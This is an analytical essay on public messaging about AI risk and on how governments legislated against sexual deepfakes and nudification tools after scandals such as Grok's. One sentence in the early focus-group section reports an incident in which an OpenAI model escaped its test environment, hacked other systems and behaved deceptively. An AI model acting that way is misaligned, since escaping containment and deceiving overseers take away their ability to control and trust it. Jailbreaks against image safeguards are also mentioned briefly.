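The think tank Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that participants read about different AI harms before researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index with a top score of 100, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

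Extinction came last here too, which makes Seismic's result more credible. Jobs did worse than in the American test, and the winner was a subject Seismic hadn't included. The best message apparently depends on the country, the alternatives tested and what is in the news that week. At the height of a scandal over fake nudes made with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, participants' written answers showed a surge of anger about child safety. Social Change Lab's project description, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists among the project's possible failures that messages that work in an experiment may not mobilise people outside it.

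In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describing a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively, and only then turning to catastrophe. Engagious found that the account of this incident appealed to men and women of both ideologies. Focus groups are too small to measure how much the order matters. But the incident could link a concrete harm story to a warning of catastrophe, because it has already happened, has no named victim and bears directly on frontier models.

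### Concern, priority and action

These results may seem to conflict with polls in which most people say they fear human extinction. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of American adults were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten humanity's survival. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* had earlier reported that 59% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and 26% disagreed.

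Polls like these measure how concerned people are when somebody else raises the subject. Without a prompt, far fewer people think of AI. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in Britain to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. An estimated 9% of adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons.

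*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so nearly all of those who expected extinction cared more about at least two other issues. The title's "don't care" is a little unfair to them, because a person can believe in a danger but see no way to prevent it, or have more urgent problems, such as paying this month's rent.

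Low priority is a problem for every AI bill, however, not only those about extinction. In Seismic's survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Supporters of a chatbot bill can appeal to child safety, which is already a priority, but supporters of a frontier bill have no such older cause, except perhaps national security.

Support for a policy is different again, because agreeing with a proposal in a poll takes no effort. *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but few of them will ever call a legislator about it.

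PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, held its largest protest yet in London in February 2026, with about 300 people attending. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts this protest with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The numbers aren't really comparable, because signing a petition is easier than travelling to a march. The Pennsylvania campaign also had no tragic victim. Its supporters had a local problem and a decision they could still change, which may be more useful to a campaign than a moving story.

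### Do legislators react in the same way?

Applying these findings to legislation is mostly guesswork. A donor decides what to do with five dollars and a survey respondent picks a slogan, but a legislator votes on a particular text while lobbyists, party leaders and colleagues press for changes. Legislators may cry at a hearing and still let the bill die in committee, or they may be unmoved by a story and vote for the bill because they expect voters to be moved.

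In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed thousands of American state legislators about AI policy and compared messages that told a story with messages that offered expert information. The stories engaged legislators about as well as the expert information did. They measured early interest, such as whether recipients followed a link, and not votes.

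Some evidence comes from other people who influence policy. *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments* describes discussions among people with a stake in a public health system, including patient representatives, about drugs the system did not yet cover. Participants who opposed general access became more willing to make an exception when they considered detailed, fictitious patients. They shifted again when a patient representative described his own experience. This looks like the identifiable victim effect, but making an exception for one patient is a much smaller step than passing a law. The discussions also had no comparison group, and the participants may only have softened what they said in front of a sick man.

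In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI took the extinction argument directly to members of Parliament. A team of three persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to publicly back AI safety measures. The campaign shows that the extinction argument can win over some politicians in private meetings, even though it comes last in tests on the public. It doesn't show that the argument works better than a harm story would have, because the members chose to sign and nobody tried a different argument on a similar group. Publicly supporting the measures also carried much less political risk than voting against the industry would.

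## How did sexual deepfakes become illegal in the United States?

American legislatures have passed more laws on deepfakes than on any other AI harm. Sexual deepfakes had identifiable victims from the beginning, but Congress did not act until May 2025. If a concrete harm story were enough to produce a federal law, Congress might have acted in 2018.

### The slow years, 2017 to 2023

In December 2017, users of the discussion site Reddit began posting pornography with the faces of female celebrities swapped in. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces how the practice spread. Their forum, r/deepfakes, had over 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018. Many of them moved to a new site, MrDeepFakes, which hosted the videos and helped people make them. By 2019 an app called DeepNude could turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a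 fake nude. It didn't work on men, because its developers had trained it only on images of women.

States already had laws they could extend. By 2023, 48 states had passed some kind of law on intimate images shared without consent, often called revenge porn (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*). Many of these laws were written for real photographs, so a fake could fall outside them. In 2019 Virginia extended its criminal law to faked images and California gave victims a right to sue, and other states gradually followed.

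Congress was slower. In 2022 it let people sue over real intimate images but not over fakes. In May 2023, before the best-known cases happened, Representative Joseph Morelle of New York introduced a bill against sexual deepfakes, but it never reached a vote.

The technology had also become easier to use by then. Early face-swapping took skill, and most of the known victims were famous. By 2023 anyone could use a *nudification tool*, an app or model feature that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, to make one from a classmate's yearbook photo within minutes. Graphika, a research firm cited by Ding and colleagues, found that 34 providers of such tools drew over 24 million visitors in September 2023.

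### Two schools and a pop star

In October 2023, Elliston Berry, a fourteen-year-old in Aledo, Texas, learned that a classmate had made fake nudes of her and her friends and shared them on Snapchat. The same month, Francesca Mani, also fourteen, learned that boys at her high school in Westfield, New Jersey, had made fake nudes of girls there. Both girls and their mothers began asking legislators for a law.

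In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew tens of millions of views before X removed it and blocked searches for her name for several days. Within a week, senators from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 search of eleven deepfake pornography sites that found images of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women.

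Congress responded faster to the Swift case, but the bill that became law is more closely tied to the schoolgirls' cases. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Berry's state, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, and Berry and Mani campaigned for it.

### Why the bill passed on the second attempt

The Senate approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act without objection in December 2024, but the House didn't vote before that Congress ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it. The Senate passed it again on 13 February 2025. The House passed it on 28 April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

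The victims and the proposal were essentially the same both times, but the politics had changed. Republicans now held both chambers and the presidency, and Cruz chaired the Senate committee that handled the bill. First Lady Melania Trump had also adopted it as a cause, and in March she campaigned for it at the Capitol alongside survivors. When enforcement began a year later, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, opened his statement by thanking her. As a presidential appointee, he had reason to praise the president's wife, but the timing of the bill's passage does suggest that her support mattered. The school cases help explain why the bill existed and why almost nobody voted against it, but not why it passed in April rather than December.

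Technology companies, including Meta and Snap, supported the bill. They already banned such images, so the new duty added fairly little to their burden. The Act also protects platforms from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image later proves to have been lawful. This fits the earlier expectation that bills pass more easily when they place little burden on whoever could block them.

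### What the Act forbids and requires

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". A forgery counts only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, couldn't distinguish it from an authentic image. This definition arguably excludes crude fakes and perhaps prominently labelled ones.

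If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the victim hadn't voluntarily exposed, in a public or commercial setting, what the image shows, and that the image isn't a matter of public concern. If the victim is a minor, they must instead show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor.

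These offences cover only publishing and threatening to publish. A student who makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it on his phone hasn't committed one, though other laws may apply, especially those on child sexual abuse material.

The second part of the Act requires platforms to let people request the removal of intimate images published without their consent. It covers public websites and apps that mainly host material from their users, as well as sites that publish such images as a regular part of their business. Email and broadband providers are exempt. A request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

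The criminal provisions took effect immediately, but Congress gave platforms a year to prepare for the removal duty. The FTC enforces that duty, and Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

### The argument over the removal duty

While Congress debated the bill, digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms would remove lawful material. Their concern has some basis in the text, because a platform risks a fine if it keeps an image but is protected if it deletes it in good faith, and the 48-hour deadline leaves little time to investigate. American copyright law has a similar removal system, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks two of its safeguards: a way for the person who posted the material to contest its removal, and liability for knowingly false requests. The Act's exception for matters of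 public concern applies only to the crimes, not to the removal duty.

Critics also worried about political misuse. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online than he was.

Supporters replied that victims can't wait for a court while other people copy the images. Berry's pictures had stayed on Snapchat for months until Cruz's office intervened, and a teenager shouldn't need a senator's help to get a photograph taken down. The duty covers only intimate images of identifiable people, and the person asking must sign the request, so it would be hard for a politician to use a dishonest request to remove an unflattering news story. But the critics' point about incentives still holds for borderline material, such as consensual pornography or a news photograph containing nudity. Only the platforms' records could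 show how often they wrongly remove such material.

### What has happened since May 2026

On 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or give people no way to make them. The week before, Ferguson had written to 15 companies, including Meta, Apple, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. The agency was still inviting complaints in September, in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The letters and complaint forms don't show how many platforms comply, so it is too early to judge the duty by its results.

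In June the Justice Department also seized several domains dedicated to publishing forged nude and sexual images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*.

### The right to sue, still waiting

Under the Act, a victim can complain to the FTC about a platform or ask prosecutors to charge the person responsible, but the Act doesn't let the victim sue that person. The DEFIANCE Act would allow such lawsuits. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, the bill covers anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake without consent, who requested and received one, or who kept one intending to share it. Victims could claim $150,000 in damages, or $250,000 if the image was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They would have ten years to sue, and labelling the image as fake would be no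 defence.

The Senate passed the bill in July 2024 and again on 13 January 2026, but by early December 2026 the House still hadn't voted on it. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) describes Hilton's second appeal to Congress that year, on 17 November. Hilton said more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her were online. If the House doesn't vote before this Congress ends in January, supporters will have to start over.

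Fear of censorship doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to the DEFIANCE Act. In *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future backs the bill because it gives victims a remedy without endangering other speech online. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) offers thin evidence of a political motive, relaying a claim from unnamed sources that Republican leaders are holding the bill back to deny Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its best-known House supporter, a success before a possible presidential campaign.

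Both bills address the same harm, had sympathetic victims and support from both parties, and passed the Senate twice. The one backed by the First Lady became law, while the other has never had a House vote. Her backing may not explain the different outcomes, because the bills also differ in substance and some members may dislike large damages awards. Even so, the comparison suggests that a moving story is not enough on its own to get a bill passed.

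### Did the law reduce deepfake pornography?

MrDeepFakes closed a week after the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The site's stated reason was that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the vote caused this. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as a single event and studied what happened afterward on the anonymous message board 4chan and two large pornography forums, which they call Website A and Website B.

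They counted weekly posts and, on the two forums, newly active contributors from November 2024 to September 2025. For each deepfake section, they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of the same site's other pornography sections that had shown similar activity trends before the vote. If the shock had deterred people, activity in the deepfake section should have fallen below its synthetic control.

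Instead, activity mostly rose. Website A's deepfake section gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week relative to its control. Website B's section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts and 11 contributors. Two other sections of Website B, for fakes and celebrities, showed no significant change. 4chan's board for adult requests gained 3,294 posts a week. The researchers classified 86% of a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board as requests for sexual deepfakes. Posters often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

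To check whether chance could explain these gaps, the researchers repeated the analysis on sections that had little to do with deepfakes. Website A's deepfake section diverged from its control more than any of the 26 others did (p = 0.037). The 4chan board also diverged the most, but only out of ten, so its result is weaker (p = 0.10). Its trend is also harder to interpret because 4chan had been offline for eleven days until just before the House vote.

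The rise on Website A began in mid-March, before the House vote and around a British deadline for websites to assess their risks from illegal content. Users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one, or something else may have attracted them. Some of the growth presumably came from people leaving MrDeepFakes, but probably not all of it. MrDeepFakes had collected about 49,000 posts over roughly seven years, or about 130 a week. Website A's weekly gain was far larger, though the two sites may count posts differently.

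The study is good evidence that a new criminal law and the loss of the largest dedicated site didn't deter people on these forums. It can't test the removal duty, because its data end almost eight months before that duty took effect. It also doesn't cover schools, where teenagers who know the law may behave differently from anonymous 4chan users.

### From punishing users to banning tools

If people move to another site whenever one closes, legislators might do better to target the services that make the images. Ding and colleagues identified 11 types of technology behind these services. Training data, AI models and the apps built on them create the images, and websites distribute them. Search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and online communities help people find the tools. Developer platforms, hosting companies and payment processors keep the business running. One audit in their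 review found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 nudification websites.

American law covers little of this. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found that only five explicitly addressed technology companies or tools. The rest mainly punished people who make, request or share the images. Minnesota added another law addressing such tools in May 2026. This table compares these state laws with the federal one.

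| Law | What it targets | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal, 2025) | Platforms that host users' material | Requires removal within 48 hours of a valid request |
| California SB 981 (2024) | Social media platforms | Requires an accessible way to report images |
| New York A8808 (2024) | Websites | Lets victims seek a court order for permanent removal |
| Tennessee HB 769 (2025) | Tools designed to make the images | Makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess them |
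| Arkansas HB 1529 (2025) | Developers of image generators | Lets the attorney general sue if a tool without reasonable safeguards made a deepfake |
| Texas SB 441 (2025) | Mainly the person who makes the image | Criminalises creation, with an exception for some AI developers |
| Minnesota HF 1606 (2026) | Websites, apps and other services | Forbids them to let users nudify images |

Tennessee's law depends on what a tool's makers designed it to do, while Arkansas's depends on how someone used it. An app built for nudification that nobody has used could therefore break the law in Tennessee but not in Arkansas.

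Minnesota's law goes furthest. It applies to general-purpose chatbots as well as dedicated apps, though Ding and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover the underlying models. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports penalties of up to $500,000 and a right for victims to sue. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously, and all but one member of the House supported it.

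The bill's history is some of the better evidence that an incident can move a stalled proposal. Minnesota legislators considered a ban in 2025, after a man used a nudification site to make images of more than 80 women he knew, but didn't pass it until the session after xAI's chatbot Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of women and children. The state later cited Grok's image generator when explaining why it had acted. But the sponsors had also had an extra year to win over colleagues, so the Grok incident may not fully explain why the bill passed.

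Resistance came after the vote, when xAI sued in July, arguing that the law violates freedom of speech. The US Justice Department took xAI's side, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. A federal appeals court has suspended the law while it considers the case, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). People who share fake nudes rarely have the money for such a challenge, which is one reason laws against them are easier to keep in force, as well as to pass.

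Some critics of the Minnesota law are not defending xAI. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology and free speech on Techdirt, thinks people should shun nudification apps, including Grok's version, but calls the law badly drafted and "ridiculously overbroad". Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, describes it as a strict-liability law, which means a company can be liable whatever it knew or intended. xAI says its image generator has rigorous protections against nudifying real people. Under strict liability, a company with good safeguards could still owe a large penalty if a determined user got around them. Arkansas avoided that problem by making a developer's liability depend on whether it had reasonable safeguards.

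## How did other countries legislate after sexual deepfake scandals?

The Grok scandal that preceded Minnesota's ban on nudification tools also led the United Kingdom and the European Union to act in 2026. South Korea had already changed its law in 2024, after a separate scandal. Lawmakers in each place could build on earlier work, and how much they still had to draft explains much of the difference in how quickly they acted.

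### South Korea: a month from scandal to law

In late August 2024, Korean media reported that sexual deepfakes of South Korean women were circulating in chatrooms on the messaging app Telegram. The country's online content regulator held an urgent meeting on 28 August, according to *S. Korea to criminalize watching or possessing sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024), a Reuters report in China Daily. Many of the victims and culprits were minors. *Seoul’s bid to curb deepfakes may have scant impact* (2024) recounts that President Yoon Suk-yeol told the authorities to eradicate the crimes, and that Telegram apologised after ignoring Seoul's concerns for years. The National Assembly changed the law on 26 September, 29 days after the meeting.

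South Korea's 2024 law built on its response to an earlier scandal, the "Nth Room" case, in which men on Telegram blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos and sold access to them. The case caused national outrage in 2020, and that year the National Assembly made it a crime to produce sexual deepfakes for distribution. It also made it a crime to possess or watch illegally filmed sexual images, but not deepfakes of adults. In 2024 legislators could close that gap by copying the existing rule.

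The amendment set a maximum of three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won (about $22,600) for possessing, buying, storing or viewing such material, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished*. The version that left committee applied to people who did so knowingly, Lokmat Times' *South Korea passes bill imposing imprisonment* (2024) reported. Making a deepfake previously carried a maximum of five years, and prosecutors had to show that the maker intended to distribute it (CBS News' *South Korea set to criminalize possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfake videos*). The new maximum is seven years, whether or not the maker intended to distribute it (Outlook India's *South Korea To Criminalise Watching Or Possessing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*). The Korean law therefore covers fakes that the maker never shows to anyone,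 which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not.

Korea's deepfake amendment was one of 70 bills that the Assembly passed with support from both sides on the same day, according to Daum's *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024). Korean politics was bitterly divided at the time, with the opposition controlling the Assembly and the president repeatedly vetoing its bills. That same day, the opposition tried and failed to override his vetoes of bills on public broadcasting and labour disputes, according to Daum's *Rival lawmakers pass livelihood bills despite ongoing clash over media, union legislation*.

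The September amendment made more people liable to prosecution but gave the police no better way to find them. On 14 November the Assembly allowed undercover investigations of digital sex crimes against adults. Viet Nam News' *Republic of Korea permits undercover probes of digital sex crimes* (2024) gives the vote as 272 out of 273. Another amendment passed that day let the police ask the communications regulator to have deepfakes deleted. These powers may matter more for crimes in closed, pseudonymous chatrooms than the two years added to the maximum sentence.

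Police figures don't show whether the amendment worked. By the time it passed in late September, police had arrested 387 people that year for deepfake sex crimes, according to The Star's *When adults too need protection* (2024). They arrested 682 people in the whole of 2024, 548 of them teenagers. The arrests before the amendment show that police could do a good deal under the old law once they focused on the subject. A rise in arrests could also mean more crime or more victims coming forward. In the first eight months of 2024, 781 victims asked a national support centre for help, 288 of them minors.

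The offenders' age is a problem for any law that relies on long sentences. A fifteen-year-old is unlikely to get seven years in prison, and a child under fourteen can't receive a criminal sentence in South Korea. *Seoul's bid to curb deepfakes may have scant impact* gave a different reason for scepticism, arguing that politicians who exploited misogyny to win elections were feeding the resentment among some young men that lay behind the abuse.

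### The United Kingdom: a finished law that nobody had switched on

Sharing a sexual deepfake was already a crime in England and Wales when the Grok scandal began. The Online Safety Act 2023 had made it an offence to share an intimate photograph or film without consent, or to threaten to share one, and both offences cover fakes. A threat counts if the person making it intends to cause fear or is reckless about doing so, and someone accused of sharing can plead a reasonable excuse (Taylor Wessing, 2026). But these offences did not cover making a deepfake and keeping it.

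Campaigners had spent years trying to close that gap. They included a survivor known as Jodie, the law professor Clare McGlynn, the group #NotYourPorn and the magazine *Glamour*, according to the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (2026). The government announced an offence of creating such images in January 2025, and Parliament included it in the Data (Use and Access) Act that summer. Ministers then did not bring the offence into force for more than six months. Critics accused the government of stalling, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*.

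Around New Year's Eve, users of X began flooding the site with images of real people that Grok had undressed, using only a photograph and a short written request. The End Violence Against Women Coalition puts the number of sexualised images at 3 million, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 showed children. These totals are rough, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated them from a sample of Grok's images. Even if the true count were much lower, this event would differ from the school cases because one company's product made the images, and it did so in public.

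On 12 January 2026 the UK technology minister, Liz Kendall, said that the offence of creating non-consensual intimate images would come into force that week. She also pressed Ofcom, the online safety regulator, for a timetable for its investigation of X (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK presses Ofcom on X's Grok probe timeline, prepares for intimate-image offenses*). Ministers made the necessary regulations on 15 January, but the offence took effect on 6 February, after what LBC's *Legislation to ban non-consensual sexual images signed amid Grok AI backlash* describes as the standard 21-day wait.

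The offence came into force about five weeks after the Grok scandal but thirteen months after the government announced the offence, so counting from the scandal makes the government look faster than it was. The scandal determined when the law started but not what it said, which fits Birkland's view of what events can do.

The offence covers anyone who intentionally creates an intimate image of an adult, or asks for one, without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. If it didn't cover requests, a person who asked a chatbot for an image could argue that the chatbot made it. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) says that prosecutors have six months to bring a case once they hold enough evidence, but no later than three years after the offence. That extension helps victims who discover an image long after somebody made it.

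xAI restricted Grok's image editing in mid-January, weeks before the offence took effect, so the new law can't have forced its hand directly. Political pressure, Ofcom's investigation and the threat of further rules are better candidates. The offence is also aimed at the person who makes the request. To reach platforms, the government said it would classify creating these images as a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act, which obliges sites to take active steps against such material. DLA Piper puts the possible fines at 10% of turnover and raises doubts about how the police will trace anonymous users. A ban on nudification tools themselves was a separate project, which ministers were already pursuing through the Crime and Policing Bill, according to IAPP's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*.

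Indonesia and Malaysia acted without new legislation. In January, their regulators used existing powers over the internet to temporarily block the chatbot Grok. This was faster than passing a law, but it cut off every user in both countries, including those who had never used Grok to make sexual deepfakes.

### The European Union: a ban added to a bill about something else

The EU already had two large laws that touched on the problem. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others. Its main rule on deepfakes required people to label them, but labelling doesn't stop anyone from making them. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the Digital Services Act could cover Grok, because Grok was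 part of X, but would miss many standalone nudification apps.

The EU's AI Act happened to be open for amendment when the Grok scandal broke. Several weeks earlier, on 19 November 2025, the European Commission had proposed a package to simplify the Act and postpone its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. After the scandal, the EU began to consider banning sexual deepfake tools (European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*), and in March 2026 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) added a ban to their negotiating position (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 7 May. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* linked the agreement to the outrage over Grok, and officials called the ban the "Grok amendment"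 (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

The EU wanted to pass the package before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules it postponed would otherwise have taken effect, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The ban applied from 2 December. A separate proposal on nudification would not have had the August deadline, and the original AI Act had taken about three years from proposal to adoption.

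MEPs voted on the whole package at once, so the result doesn't show how many of them supported the ban. In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote, the two MEPs who steered the package through Parliament emphasized different benefits. Arba Kokalari mostly celebrated less red tape, while Michael McNamara stressed the protection of women. The package combined a popular rule against a specific harm with a measure that relieved companies of other duties, at least for a while.

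The text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or alters realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has given explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. A company that provides a system breaks the ban if it intended the system for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if all of the following are true:

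- the system's design or abilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result;
- users can obtain it without significant technical modification;
- the company has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A business that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make the forbidden material. The AI Act doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so national criminal law still covers cases such as a schoolboy using an app to make sexual deepfakes.

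These tests put the EU closer to Arkansas than to Minnesota, since a provider's liability can depend on its safeguards. Open-source developers had worried about such liability because they can't supervise what people do with a model once they have released it. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued in April that providers who take reasonable precautions shouldn't be liable for jailbreaks, or tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The final text addresses much of that concern by taking account of how a provider released its system. But it also requires providers to anticipate foreseeable ways of getting round their safeguards, and the meaning of "sufficiently" leaves much room for dispute.

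The drafters also conceded in the text that the ban interferes with freedom of expression, but they defended it as narrow because it excludes cartoons, consensual images and art that doesn't realistically depict an identifiable person. Medical images and apps for trying on clothes can also be legal.

### Did the European ban take the tools offline?

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, the first day of the EU's ban. The finding comes from research that Green MEPs commissioned from a German think tank, described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth site, which was governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone. Together the ten had attracted over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. A first-day check is a harsh test, and the Greens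 wanted to press for enforcement, but the companies had known since the summer when the ban would start.

The European Commission began with businesses that help people find nudification tools, sending requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies that break the ban itself risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines on what the ban means were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

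Some countries weren't ready to enforce the ban. In late November, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework, The Brussels Times reported, and the Belgian parliament had set no date for a vote on the necessary law. Haste over Grok can explain only part of this, because the AI Act already required member states to name their authorities by August 2025. Still, one national regulator had told Tech Policy Press in June that the EU hadn't yet settled how to divide the work between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office.

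Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule as much as it needed to enforce its existing ones. X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without mentioning Grok as a risk, and in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission was still investigating X in December 2026, almost a year after the images appeared. Vergnolle's argument is persuasive for Grok but weaker for the standalone sites, which the Digital Services Act hardly covers and the new ban describes almost exactly.

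### Australia and Spain: misleading dates and a slow bill

In early May 2024, amid public anger about men killing women, the Australian government announced a law against sharing sexual deepfakes. It introduced the bill days before news broke in June that somebody had made fake nudes of about 50 girls at a school in Bacchus Marsh, near Melbourne. The federal parliament passed the law eleven weeks later, in August, with a maximum sentence of six years in prison, or seven if the person who shared the image had also made it. The school case can't have prompted the bill, though it may have helped it through parliament.

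Spain's government took eighteen months to propose a specific deepfake offence after a scandal that should have prompted quick legislation. In September 2023, more than twenty girls in the small town of Almendralejo learned that boys they knew had used an app to make fake nudes of them. The victims were children, and the police soon identified the boys. One of the mothers, a doctor with a large online following, spoke out at once, and the story was reported around the world. The government sent the bill to parliament in March 2025.

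One likely reason is that Spain's courts could already convict the boys. In 2024 a youth court gave fifteen of them a year's probation under existing offences, including the one on child abuse images. It is harder to argue that a country urgently needs a new crime when prosecutors can already win convictions. The government also lacked its own majority and put the new offence into a much wider bill on children and the internet, which gave other parties more to disagree about. The DEFIANCE Act also failed to become law quickly, despite sympathetic victims.

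### Why some governments moved in weeks

This table compares what lawmakers had before they acted with what the new rules left undone.

| Place | Starting point | Main target of the new rule | Unfinished business |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Offences from 2020 that legislators could extend | People who make, keep or view deepfakes | Undercover powers, which followed in November 2024 |
| United Kingdom | A complete offence, not yet in force | People who create or request them | A ban on the tools |
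| European Union | An AI law already open for amendment | Companies that provide the tools | Final guidelines; enforcers in some countries |
| Australia | Federal offences written for real images | People who share them | Making an image without sharing it |

The clearest common feature of the fast cases is a legal text that needed little work. Party control explains less. Britain's government had a large majority but didn't need it, because ministers can bring into force an offence that Parliament has already passed. No party controls the European Parliament. South Korea's president and Assembly fought over almost everything else but agreed on this subject, much as Republicans and Democrats did on the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

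Free-speech law also matters, though perhaps less for how quickly a legislature can act than for what it can ban and keep banned. GZERO Media's *South Korea banned deepfakes. Is that a realistic solution for the US?* raises the question of whether Americans could copy the Korean rule on viewing. That would be difficult because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that the First Amendment protects possession of obscene material at home, and it has made an exception only for images of child abuse. The First Amendment didn't stop Minnesota from passing its ban in May 2026, two months before the EU published its own, but it gave xAI a way to have the ban suspended afterwards.

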